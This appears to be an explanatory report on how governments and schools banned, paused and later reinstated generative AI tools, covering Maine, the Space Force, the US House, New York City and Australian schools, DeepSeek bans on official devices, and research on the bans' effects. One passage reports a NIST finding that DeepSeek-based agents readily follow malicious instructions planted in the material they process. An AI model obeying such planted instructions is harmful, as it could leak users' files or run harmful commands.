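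The default is different for software that Maine approved before it included AI features. If the manufacturer adds a generative tool, the product stays approved unless MaineIT's leadership withdraws the approval. Agencies must review these products at least once a year. Keeping the products approved lets employees continue to use a word processor after an update, but it also means that they can receive new AI features before MaineIT has examined them.

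### The Space Force's "strategic pause"

The US Space Force, which operates American military satellites, imposed its ban on 29 September 2023. Lisa Costa, its chief technology and innovation officer, told its members to stop entering government data into web-based generative AI tools and barred them from using such tools on government computers without her office's approval.

The memo cited "data aggregation risks", according to KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*. In security, the phrase usually refers to pieces of information that are harmless separately but sensitive when combined. A company that collects questions from hundreds of Guardians could hold such information. Stars and Stripes, which carried Bloomberg's original report, noted that Costa also had concerns about cybersecurity and procurement rules but did not explain them further. But she also wrote that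 generative AI would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce".

The best-known figure for the number of people affected comes from Nicolas Chaillan, whose company sells Ask Sage, a service that gives government users access to several companies' models. He said roughly 500 Space Force Guardians had used it in the previous six months without a security incident. A Pentagon spokesperson could not verify how many people used the service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*. The figure also leaves out anyone who used ChatGPT or another public chatbot, so the true number could be higher.

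Chaillan, who had been the first chief software officer of the Air Force and the Space Force, was angry about the pause. He called it "very short-sighted", told Costa that it would put the United States years behind China, and predicted that Guardians would use their personal devices instead. He had a commercial interest in the matter, and a pause in one small service was unlikely to set the country back by years.

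His stronger complaint was that the Air Force had already approved Ask Sage and that 6,500 of its people were still using it. The Space Force belongs to the Department of the Air Force, so two parts of the same department had reached opposite conclusions about the same product. The Pentagon let each service decide whether to authorise Ask Sage temporarily, and only for unclassified information that the service could release to the public. But Costa does not appear to have publicly explained why the Space Force needed to be stricter.

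#### How the pause ended

No public document appears to record the end of the pause. Costa's office hoped to issue new guidance within about 30 days of the memo, but it is unclear whether it did. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for members of both services. Guardians used it mostly for routine writing such as performance reviews.

In February 2025, Seth Whitworth, a senior Space Force official for data and cyber matters, gave the fullest account of the service's 2023 pause. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*, he recalled a fear "that data would leak" and said the service had since worked with the Air Force and the Defense Department to re-establish guidelines. He described the pause as over in practice but did not say when or on what terms it had ended. The Space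 Force's later data and AI plan, summarised in Air University's *Space Force Publishes 2025 Data AI Strategic Action Plan*, emphasises teaching Guardians to use AI.

In 2023 Chaillan raised the possibility that the military was planning to build its own tool, which he thought would waste taxpayers' money. The Air Force laboratory released one eight months later. A chatbot run by the military addressed the worry about sending data to outside companies, but its release does not show that the Space Force imposed the pause to make room for it.

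### The US House of Representatives

The House restricted ChatGPT but never banned it completely. On 23 June 2023 its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, told offices that they could use only ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version. *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data* (Szpindor, 2023) set three conditions. Staff had to turn on the privacy settings, which were off by default, so that OpenAI would not keep their history or train on their conversations. They could paste in only text that was already public. They could use the chatbot only for "research and evaluation", not as part of their regular work.

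The last condition allowed a staff member to ask ChatGPT to summarise a published report as an experiment but not as a routine task, even though the risk to House data was the same. FedScoop reported that Representative Ted Lieu, one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, objected to the limits, arguing that staff should be free to use AI tools as they saw fit.

Lawyers and cybersecurity staff for the House's administrators reviewed ChatGPT Plus, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot. The House was a large enough customer to negotiate with OpenAI. The administrators preferred ChatGPT Plus and approved it after the company agreed to change its legal terms, according to the deputy administrator's testimony to a House committee, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Clocker, 2024).

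The administrators also ran a trial from April 2023, giving free licences to more than 200 staff in about 150 offices, who had to report regularly on how they used the chatbot. Participants said it saved time on letters and helped with writer's block, but found it unreliable on legislation and court cases. Volunteers with free licences are likely to be more enthusiastic than average, so the trial was more useful for finding uses and weaknesses than for measuring time saved. By December the administrators were discussing whether to let staff use ChatGPT in their normal work, according to the Committee on House Administration's *House Administration December Flash Report* (2023).

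#### Copilot

In March 2024, however, the House banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot. Szpindor told offices that Copilot was "unauthorized for House use" because it might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024) reported that her staff would remove it from all House Windows devices and block it.

The House had never authorised Copilot, so only the block was new. The June 2023 notice excluded every chatbot except ChatGPT Plus, and Clocker testified in January 2024 that the other commercial products did not meet House requirements. Microsoft was building Copilot into Windows and Office, which the House already used, so employees could now start using an unauthorised chatbot without installing anything. Clocker had expected this problem and said that about 160 approved cloud services would need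 a new security review if they added AI. Maine's policy, by contrast, lets approved products keep their approval when they add AI.

From the beginning, the Copilot ban covered only the commercial version. Szpindor's office promised to evaluate a version for government users once Microsoft released one, and Microsoft said it planned to deliver such tools later that year.

The House allowed Copilot in September 2025. Technical staff had been testing it since June, and administrators planned to extend it to other staff through November, with up to 6,000 licences for a year. Members and staff would also get a basic Copilot chatbot with "heightened legal and data protections", according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025).

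House Speaker Mike Johnson emphasized efficiency and competition more than security. He said AI would save the government money, and FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* quotes him as saying the United States "can and must win the AI race". Price may also have helped, since AI companies were offering their products to the federal government for $1, and Johnson's office said it was discussing that price with Microsoft.

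The added data protections are still the best explanation, because they address the reason the House gave for the ban. Politics and price may explain the timing, and why the House bought thousands of licences instead of just permitting the product. The House does not appear to have published its security assessment, so outsiders cannot check what had changed since March 2024.

### New York City's schools

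New York City's education department confirmed in early January 2023 that it had blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks, five weeks after the chatbot's release. A spokesperson cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about the safety and accuracy of the answers. She said ChatGPT might give quick answers but did not build critical thinking or problem-solving skills. Los Angeles and Baltimore also blocked it, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*.

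The block did not stop pupils from opening ChatGPT at home or on their own phones with mobile data, whereas the suspensions during China's university entrance exam reached every user in the country. Schools could also ask for access to study the technology behind the chatbot. In Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, said that people had once had the same fears about Google. He suggested that a class could ask ChatGPT for a basic essay and then work out how to improve it.

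The schools chancellor, David Banks, announced the reversal in May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential to help pupils and teachers, and that pupils would work in a world where they needed to understand it. He said the initial caution had been justified. He also played down the block, noting that YouTube, Netflix and Roblox were on the same list of restricted sites and that any school could request access to them.

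Banks's department had consulted technology companies and teachers. Some of the teachers were already using AI to plan lessons or having pupils check its answers. Banks was persuaded that schools should teach pupils about AI. That is a good reason to allow it in some lessons, but it does not address the risk that pupils will copy their homework from it. He did not offer evidence that ChatGPT had become more accurate or that pupils who used it learned as much as before.

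#### Rules arrived three years later

Banks promised a toolkit for teachers and a place for them to share what they had learned. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reported that the city announced an AI Policy Lab in October 2023. But the school system did not release its first general guidance on AI until 24 March 2026, nearly three years after it lifted the block.

The March guidance from New York City Public Schools (2026) sorted uses of AI by risk with a "traffic light" system. Staff could use AI to brainstorm, schedule or draft messages that contained nothing sensitive. They could not use it to grade work, counsel pupils or monitor behaviour. The department asked for comments until 8 May.

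Many of the comments were hostile. In April, parents and other campaigners delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures asking for a two-year moratorium on AI in classrooms. One campaigner pointed out that the mayor controls the schools and could order a moratorium himself (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*). In June, 29 members of the City Council demanded an immediate pause, writing that the draft had no measures to deal with AI's effects on basic skills, creativity or mental health (Fordham, 2026).

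#### The moratorium of September 2026

On 2 September 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from 2-K (the city's programme for two-year-olds) through eighth grade (about age 13). It affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the school system, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026).

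The city had blocked one website for everyone in 2023. The new rule covers any software in which pupils themselves use generative AI, including reading tutors, but applies only to younger children. It makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI. Up to 50,000 high school pupils can take part in teacher-supervised trials of five programs, and all high school pupils will have two 45-minute lessons a year about AI.

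In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026), the mayor said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits children in elementary or middle school, apart from research paid for by companies that would profit. Unlike Banks, he wanted evidence of a benefit before allowing the tools. This is a reasonable standard for software that a school requires six-year-olds to use, although a lack of independent studies does not show that the software harms them.

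Mamdani said the city would extend or amend the policy depending on the first year's results. The city may not learn much about younger children in that time, because all five trials are in high schools. A coalition of pupils, parents, teachers and outside experts will assess the moratorium, but it will have few classrooms for comparison because nearly all younger pupils are under the same rule.

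Eight days before the start of term, it was unclear how New York City officials would enforce the rule. They said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs but had not said which ones, and they had earlier admitted that they had little data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Los Angeles has also restricted pupils' use of AI again, according to the headline of Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026).

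### Australia's public schools

Australian states started blocking ChatGPT in public schools in January 2023, mainly because pupils could use it to cheat. New South Wales acted first, and Queensland and Tasmania had followed by the last week of the month. Victoria and Western Australia also imposed bans. Pearlman (2023) reports in *Australian states block ChatGPT in schools* that education experts largely opposed the bans and compared them to banning Google.

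Accounts differ on how many Australian states and territories banned ChatGPT in schools. SBS's *Amid ChatGPT bans in Australian schools, educators consider risks and benefits* counted at least five states. *Artificial intelligence such as ChatGPT to be allowed in Australian schools*, a later report reproduced by AACRAO, an American association of university registrars, says that every state and territory except South Australia restricted ChatGPT. That would add the two mainland territories, and it is consistent with the South Australian government's statement in July that it was the only jurisdiction without a ban.

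The restrictions applied to public schools, and in Western Australia teachers could still use ChatGPT outside school to prepare lessons, according to SSTUWA, the state's teachers' union. Many private schools used it freely in class. The Educator's *Why the ChatGPT ban in public schools is being reversed* reported a new worry that public school pupils would fall behind as a result. This problem grew worse the longer the bans lasted.

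#### The national framework

Australia's federal, state and territory education ministers agreed in February 2023 to write a national framework for generative AI in schools. A draft went out for consultation in mid-2023, and iTnews' *Australian public schools to workshop framework for generative AI use* reported that the ban might soon end. The ministers approved the final framework on 5 October. Jason Clare, the federal education minister, admitted that pupils were already using AI for their homework and that "we're playing catch-up".

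The ministers' *Communiqué* (Australian Department of Education, 2023) set the first school term of 2024, which begins around the end of January, as the framework's start date. It did not itself lift any ban. Each state had to carry out the framework in its own schools, and some had started trials before the ministers approved it. The framework is guidance for schools on managing risks such as errors, bias, misuse of personal information and cheating in assessments.

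The ministers also gave A$1 million to Education Services Australia, which the education departments own, to tell software makers what schools expected of AI products. This project was still on the national work plan for 2024–25, so schools had permission to use AI well before they had a common standard for choosing products.

Ministers review the framework every year. The Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* found that the framework had correctly anticipated risks such as deepfakes and represented best practice. The taskforce that carried out the review had also revised the draft framework, so it was assessing its own work. It was still only scoping possible research into how AI affects learning.

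New South Wales now deals with cheating more directly. Under a 2024 policy, pupils who use AI in an assignment without approval breach academic integrity rules, and they must complete a unit on honest work before taking the courses for their final school certificate, according to AACRAO's *How education departments across Australia are cracking down on students using AI*. The approval rule also applies to homework, which a block on the school network could not cover.

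#### South Australia's chatbot

South Australia allowed AI from the start, though not for graded work. In July 2023 its government announced that eight schools would spend eight weeks testing a chatbot developed with Microsoft. The chatbot used the same technology as ChatGPT but had stronger privacy controls and filters for inappropriate material, according to the Premier of South Australia (2023).

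The chatbot, later named EdChat, became available to all public secondary pupils in the last term of 2025 (South Australian Department for Education, *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools*, 2025). South Australia never had a ban, but the chatbot addressed the worries about privacy and unsuitable content that had led other states to impose theirs. The government needed more than two years to expand it from the trial to every public high school. Good privacy controls don't stop pupils from using a chatbot to write their essays, so the state had to handle cheating through its rules on graded work.

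### Who could end the bans?

In nearly every case, the office that imposed the ban could also write the rules or obtain the tool that allowed it to end.

| Ban | Who imposed it | What followed | Who wrote or obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools, 2023 | Education department | Open access and resources for teachers | Education department |
| Australian public schools | State and territory authorities | National framework and local rules | Education ministers jointly |
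| Maine | MaineIT | Policy with a list of approved tools | MaineIT |
| Space Force | Technology office | New guidelines and a military chatbot | Space Force with the Air Force and Defense Department |
| US House, Copilot | Chief administrative officer | Licences with stronger data protection | Chief administrative officer, from Microsoft |

MaineIT could end its moratorium without asking OpenAI to change anything, by telling employees what not to type into generative AI tools. South Korea's privacy commission, which had taken DeepSeek's chatbot off the market, had to wait for the company to change its practices.

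The pattern is weaker for the Space Force and the House. The Space Force got its chatbot from another part of the military, while the House depended on OpenAI to change its terms and on Microsoft to offer an acceptable version of Copilot. That dependence may partly explain why the House took longer to allow Copilot than New York City's schools took to allow ChatGPT, though schools and legislatures also have very different confidential information to protect.

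Because these offices could reverse their own decisions, they had little need to show that the original danger had passed. Banks lifted New York's block without new evidence about learning, and the Space Force let its pause lapse without announcing an end. The same freedom allowed Mamdani to impose a broader restriction three years later without a new law. The freedom to end a ban does not guarantee that it will end. Taiwan and Australia could withdraw their 2025 bans on DeepSeek on official devices just as easily, but they set no end date for them.

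## Why did governments ban DeepSeek on official devices, and have the bans been lifted?

Governments banned DeepSeek on official devices in early 2025 mainly because the company stores users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. None of the governments discussed here appears to have lifted its ban by early December 2026, and none seems to have told DeepSeek what changes would get a ban lifted. Congress has since passed bans for the US military and intelligence agencies into law, and Texas has added more Chinese AI developers to its ban list.

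### The bans of early 2025

The US Navy acted first, on 24 January 2025, three days before DeepSeek became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The Navy told its personnel not to use the company's models "in any capacity", according to Christakis and Raj. The Pentagon's IT agency blocked the website on 28 January. The House of Representatives declared the app unauthorised on 30 January, and NASA banned it a day later.

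Other governments followed within about two weeks.

| Government | Date in 2025 | Instrument | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's finance ministry | 29 January | Office memorandum | All AI tools, including ChatGPT, on office devices |
| Texas | 31 January | Governor's order adding DeepSeek to a list of prohibited technologies | State devices, and personal devices used for work |
| Taiwan | 31 January, widened on 3 February | Cybersecurity rules of 2019 and an order by the premier | Government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies |
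| Australia | 4 February | Mandatory direction by the head of the Department of Home Affairs | Federal systems and devices |
| South Korea | Early February | Separate blocks by individual ministries | Defence, foreign affairs, interior and trade ministries, among others |
| New York | 10 February | Governor's ban | Devices and networks that the state manages |
| Virginia | 11 February | Executive Order 46 | State devices and networks |

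These governments imposed their bans without passing new laws, unlike Kansas, which passed one in April. The South Korean ministries' blocks were separate from the privacy commission's case, which led DeepSeek to suspend downloads for the public.

Texas went further than most by including private phones. Its ban also applies to contractors (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps*, 2025).

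India's memorandum was the only one in the table that did not single out Chinese products. The finance ministry's expenditure department wrote that tools "such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek etc." put the confidentiality of government documents at risk, and advised staff to strictly avoid them. This was one ministry's advice, so Christakis and Raj overstate it when they call it a binding instruction for the whole Indian bureaucracy. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was meanwhile open to hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers after security checks. Two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court that February to ban DeepSeek throughout India. In October the court was still asking the government how it planned to deal with the risks.

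### How an official's question could reach the Chinese state

DeepSeek's privacy policy says the company stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, as Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) noted. A civil servant who pastes a draft contract into the app therefore sends a copy to a server in China.

Chinese agencies could ask DeepSeek for user data. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, could hardly refuse, and foreign users might never find out. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government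 devices*, Stephanie Foster, who signed the Australian direction, cited this kind of exposure and DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" as reasons for the ban.

Security researchers found further problems. In late January, the firm Wiz discovered a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem. NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, found that DeepSeek's iPhone app switched off an Apple protection that enforces encrypted connections, and that it sent some data unencrypted. Feroot, another firm, found code on the web login page that could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that American regulators had barred from the US market.

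Virginia's governor cited the China Mobile code in his order. The code is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, although they could not rule it out for other users. Oregon's technology office cited DeepSeek's stated right to record typing patterns, a right the company said it had never used.

The Associated Press published Feroot's finding on 5 February, after Texas, Taiwan and Australia had acted. Those governments acted mainly because of where the data went and whose law applied to it. The other flaws would have been easier for DeepSeek to fix. No government appears to have published proof that Chinese agencies obtained an official's data from DeepSeek. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company shared user information with China's surveillance network, but the US government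 does not seem to have released evidence for this.

### The app and the downloadable model

DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download R1, the model that made the company famous, and run it without DeepSeek's app or website. The full version needs a server with several specialised chips, while smaller versions run on a good laptop. A model on a computer with no internet connection cannot send data to China, so the main reason for the bans does not apply to it.

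Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the company did not allow employees to use the DeepSeek app, although Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its own cloud servers.

The Australian state of Victoria makes the same distinction explicitly. Its *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* exempts open-source language models that run locally on a government system, if the "entire codebase" is open to inspection and the agency has taken suitable precautions. It is unclear whether R1 meets the codebase requirement, since DeepSeek released the weights but not the training data or all of its training code. Inspecting the code also reveals little about a model's behaviour, which depends mostly on the weights.

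Virginia's order covers only the DeepSeek app, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025). The order doesn't explicitly exempt the downloadable model, but its wording doesn't cover a copy that runs without the app.

Other authorities also ban the model itself. The Navy's instruction covered DeepSeek's models in general. The University of Idaho, applying the US Department of Energy's requirements, banned downloadable DeepSeek models from all devices the department owns. According to Byte Back, a privacy law newsletter, the Kansas statute covers any AI model controlled by China or one of five other countries, with exemptions for police and cybersecurity work.

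Running a local copy of DeepSeek can still be risky. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in September 2025 that software agents built on a DeepSeek model were, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they process. An agent with this weakness could leak files or run harmful commands wherever it is hosted. This risk differs from the one most governments cited, and an agency can test for it before deciding whether to use the model.

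### Proposals that went further

#### Federal devices

In February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would have made every federal agency remove DeepSeek from its systems. The bill had not passed by late January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj, and it does not appear to have passed since.

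Congress instead put part of the idea into the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The main provision is in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, from AGORA's database of AI laws. It gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. This includes downloaded models and their successors. Contractors may not use such AI in their Pentagon work, but the section does not stop them from using it for other customers. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, testing, military operations and other critical functions.

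The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section as also prohibiting AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text requires the secretary only to consider excluding other companies' products.

A second provision, for the intelligence agencies, covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" on national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. That definition probably excludes an offline copy of the model. Neither section has an end date, so only Congress can repeal them. Civilian agencies still depend on their own rules.

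#### Private use

On 29 January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much more drastic bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, exporting American AI to China, and joint research. Downloading a model's weights from a Chinese company could count as importing them, and the penalties were those of export control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison. A student who ran R1 on a laptop might therefore have committed a serious crime, even though no data would have left the machine. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have advanced further.

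The Trump administration also considered banning DeepSeek for the general public, but no national ban followed. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that officials were discussing whether to remove the app from American app stores, and the New York Times reported in April that they were debating whether to bar Americans from using DeepSeek's services. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed to a possible legal basis, a 2019 executive order that lets the government restrict foreign information technology on security grounds. The Commerce Department had used that power in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky.

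The idea of restricting private use returned in July 2026, this time for businesses, according to Cooper's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (2026). In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill that would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### Is a model's origin a good measure of risk?

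In February 2025, China's foreign ministry accused governments of defining national security too broadly and politicising trade and technology. It said Beijing had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This assurance doesn't address the main concern, because a demand under the National Intelligence Law would be legal in China.

Critics of bans based on origin argue that confidential data is at risk in any outside company's chatbot. India's finance ministry took this view, and so did Maine when it paused all generative AI. The United States can also compel its companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and its foreign intelligence law allows surveillance of foreigners overseas without an individual warrant. American chatbots therefore carry some of the same risk for the Australian and Indian governments.

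Defenders of the bans reply that it matters which government can demand the data. Australia shares intelligence with the United States and regards China as a source of espionage, so it can reasonably treat the two countries differently. Companies can also challenge many American demands in independent courts, which they could not expect to do in China. According to Verdict, the Australian government said its ban was about risk and not DeepSeek's Chinese origin, but the two are hard to separate when the risk comes from Chinese law.

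Country of origin is a sensible criterion for an app that sends data to its maker, but much less useful for a downloaded model, where the agency needs to know how the model behaves and who runs the server. An agency can also easily evade a ban on named companies by accident, because a supplier can adapt a Chinese model and sell it under another name.

In 2026 the US State Department raised a separate complaint, telling its diplomats to warn other countries about Chinese models allegedly trained on the output of American ones, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. DeepSeek has denied intentionally using data generated by OpenAI's models. The allegation, if true, is a reason to penalise the company, but it does not make the app more likely to leak an official's files.

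### Which bans still stand?

The evidence on whether the bans have been lifted is clearest for Australia and the United States. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* still listed the DeepSeek direction in August 2026, and Global Trade Alert's *Australia* records no revocation date. In October 2025 the department introduced a general list of products that agencies must remove, so future bans will not need separate directions.

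Texas expanded its ban list in January 2026. The 4 February version includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). New York's ban still applied at one of its state universities in January, as Zamer (2026) told staff and students in *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban*. Virginia also changed governors that month, but in June Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia's executive order banning use of Deepseek* still listed the order as adopted.

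Taiwan's legislature wrote the general ban on products that endanger national cybersecurity into law in August 2025, which makes a quiet withdrawal less likely. It is less clear whether the bans in South Korea and India are still in force. The South Korean ministries do not appear to have announced an end to their blocks when the app returned to the stores, and India's finance ministry does not seem to have withdrawn its memorandum, but any of these ministries could have relaxed its rules internally.

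Several bans allow exceptions. Victoria lets agencies use DeepSeek's products for law enforcement and regulatory work, on a separate device and with only public information. These exceptions don't give DeepSeek a way to get the bans lifted. South Korea's privacy commission could ask the company for a Korean privacy policy and an end to certain data transfers, but DeepSeek cannot exempt itself from Chinese law. It could perhaps store foreign officials' data outside China under another company's control, but no government has publicly offered to lift a ban in return.

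### The House chairmen's report of November 2026

Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation on 20 November 2026. They examined how American companies build Chinese open-weight models into their own products and were no longer concerned mainly with the app, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

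They make 12 recommendations, summarised in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They say the government should bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want it to test Chinese models systematically, support an American open-weight alternative, and develop an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The proposed bans are far narrower than Hawley's and would still let a food delivery company use a Chinese model for customer service.

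The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress received a warning about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it from American networks. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they argue that models will be harder to trace because users can copy, modify and rename them. That is a good argument for the bill of materials, because without it an agency could not enforce a ban on models hidden inside other companies' software. The comparison is less convincing on cost, because replacing a model can take months of work, as the chairmen note, but does not require removing physical equipment.

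They also cite attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek on official devices or for federal contractors would not have prevented these attacks, because anyone can download the model's weights.

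## Did the restrictions change what people did?

Restrictions on chatbots have changed companies' behavior more clearly than people's. Researchers found signs of ChatGPT more often in scientific papers from countries where OpenAI refuses to offer it than in papers from elsewhere. Italians were looking for ways around their 2023 ban by its first working day, but financial analysts in Italy seem to have used AI less during the ban. No before-and-after figures appear to exist for the bans in American and Australian offices and schools.

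### ChatGPT in scientific papers

If OpenAI's geoblock worked, scientists in China and Russia should hardly have used ChatGPT. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested this on preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts. Early versions overused certain words, such as "delve". They had ChatGPT polish a set of abstracts and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. In tests, which included papers whose authors had disclosed using AI, the classifier did better than the commercial detectors GPTZero and ZeroGPT.

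By August 2023 the classifier was flagging about 12.6 per cent of preprints. The share was 22.3 per cent for China and 11.1 per cent for countries with legal access. Bao and colleagues then adjusted for subject and month, and counted a preprint as "without access" only if none of its authors lived in a country that OpenAI served. The table shows the remaining gap in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error calculated from their results. A positive number means more use in the restricted countries.

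| Preprints compared | First months after ChatGPT's release | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine (bioRxiv, medRxiv) | 0.0 ± 1.8 | +7.9 ± 1.4 |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and others (arXiv) | −2.1 ± 2.5 | +2.2 ± 1.6 |
| Only Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 ± 2.2 | +2.2 ± 1.6 |

This is good evidence that the geoblock did not keep scientists away from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that prohibition made them use it more. The early figures are too imprecise to show much. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged only about 2.6 per cent of non-computational preprints from countries that had access at the start, so the geoblock could have halved use in the other countries without producing a detectable gap. The whole period appears to run into 2024, when Chinese scientists could legally use Ernie Bot and other approved chatbots, and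 the classifier may have flagged some text written with those too. Those chatbots can't explain the whole gap, because it opened before they became widely available.

Countries also differ in how much their scientists need help with English. The comparison within Asia partly addresses this, but China and South Korea differ in more than their access to ChatGPT. The classifier also detects only polished abstracts, so it can pick up a scientist in Shanghai who uses ChatGPT to improve their English but not one in Boston who uses it to write code or summarise papers. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide a real effect of the restrictions. They also warn that their prompts, such as "Please polish the following abstract", may not match what scientists in every country type.

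Other evidence is mixed. In a survey of researchers and clinicians by the scientific publisher Elsevier, reported by The Decoder, 39 per cent of respondents in China used AI for work, compared with 30 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in India. The survey covered AI of any kind, so it doesn't show how many respondents in China used ChatGPT.

Programming looks different. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied another classifier to 80 million code contributions on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1 per cent of new Python functions submitted by American contributors, compared with 15.4 per cent in Russia and 11.7 per cent in China. Restrictions may have contributed to the difference, but Chinese programmers had plenty of legal chatbots by then, so the geoblock on ChatGPT is unlikely to be the main reason.

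The disagreement also matters for other research. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs measured ChatGPT's effect on the programming forum Stack Overflow partly by comparing it with Russian and Chinese forums, which they assumed ChatGPT had affected less. If programmers on those forums were using ChatGPT as freely as the scientists seem to have, the comparison would understate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow.

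### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Economists have studied Italy's 2023 order more closely than any other ban because it came suddenly and affected one country while its neighbours kept ChatGPT. Comparing changes in Italy with changes in those countries over the same days removes the influence of anything that affected both.

While Italy's ban was still in force, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers on GitHub fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days. The paper measured output by releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation had roughly a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity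 did not change significantly. Developers without an affiliation showed no effect, and the drop in releases had disappeared by the third business day.

A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced developers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The increase in accepted changes is much more robust than the increase in daily output to a correction for testing many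 outcomes at once. Experienced developers resolved somewhat fewer reported bugs and requests.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code whose errors they couldn't spot, so losing access to it saved them time. They concede that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using sixteen weeks of data on 88,022 people. Productivity, which they measured by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 per cent in Italy during the ban. It fell by 15.2 per cent among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and did not change significantly among the others. Developers also took up about 8 per cent fewer new programming languages, though this result is only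 marginally significant.

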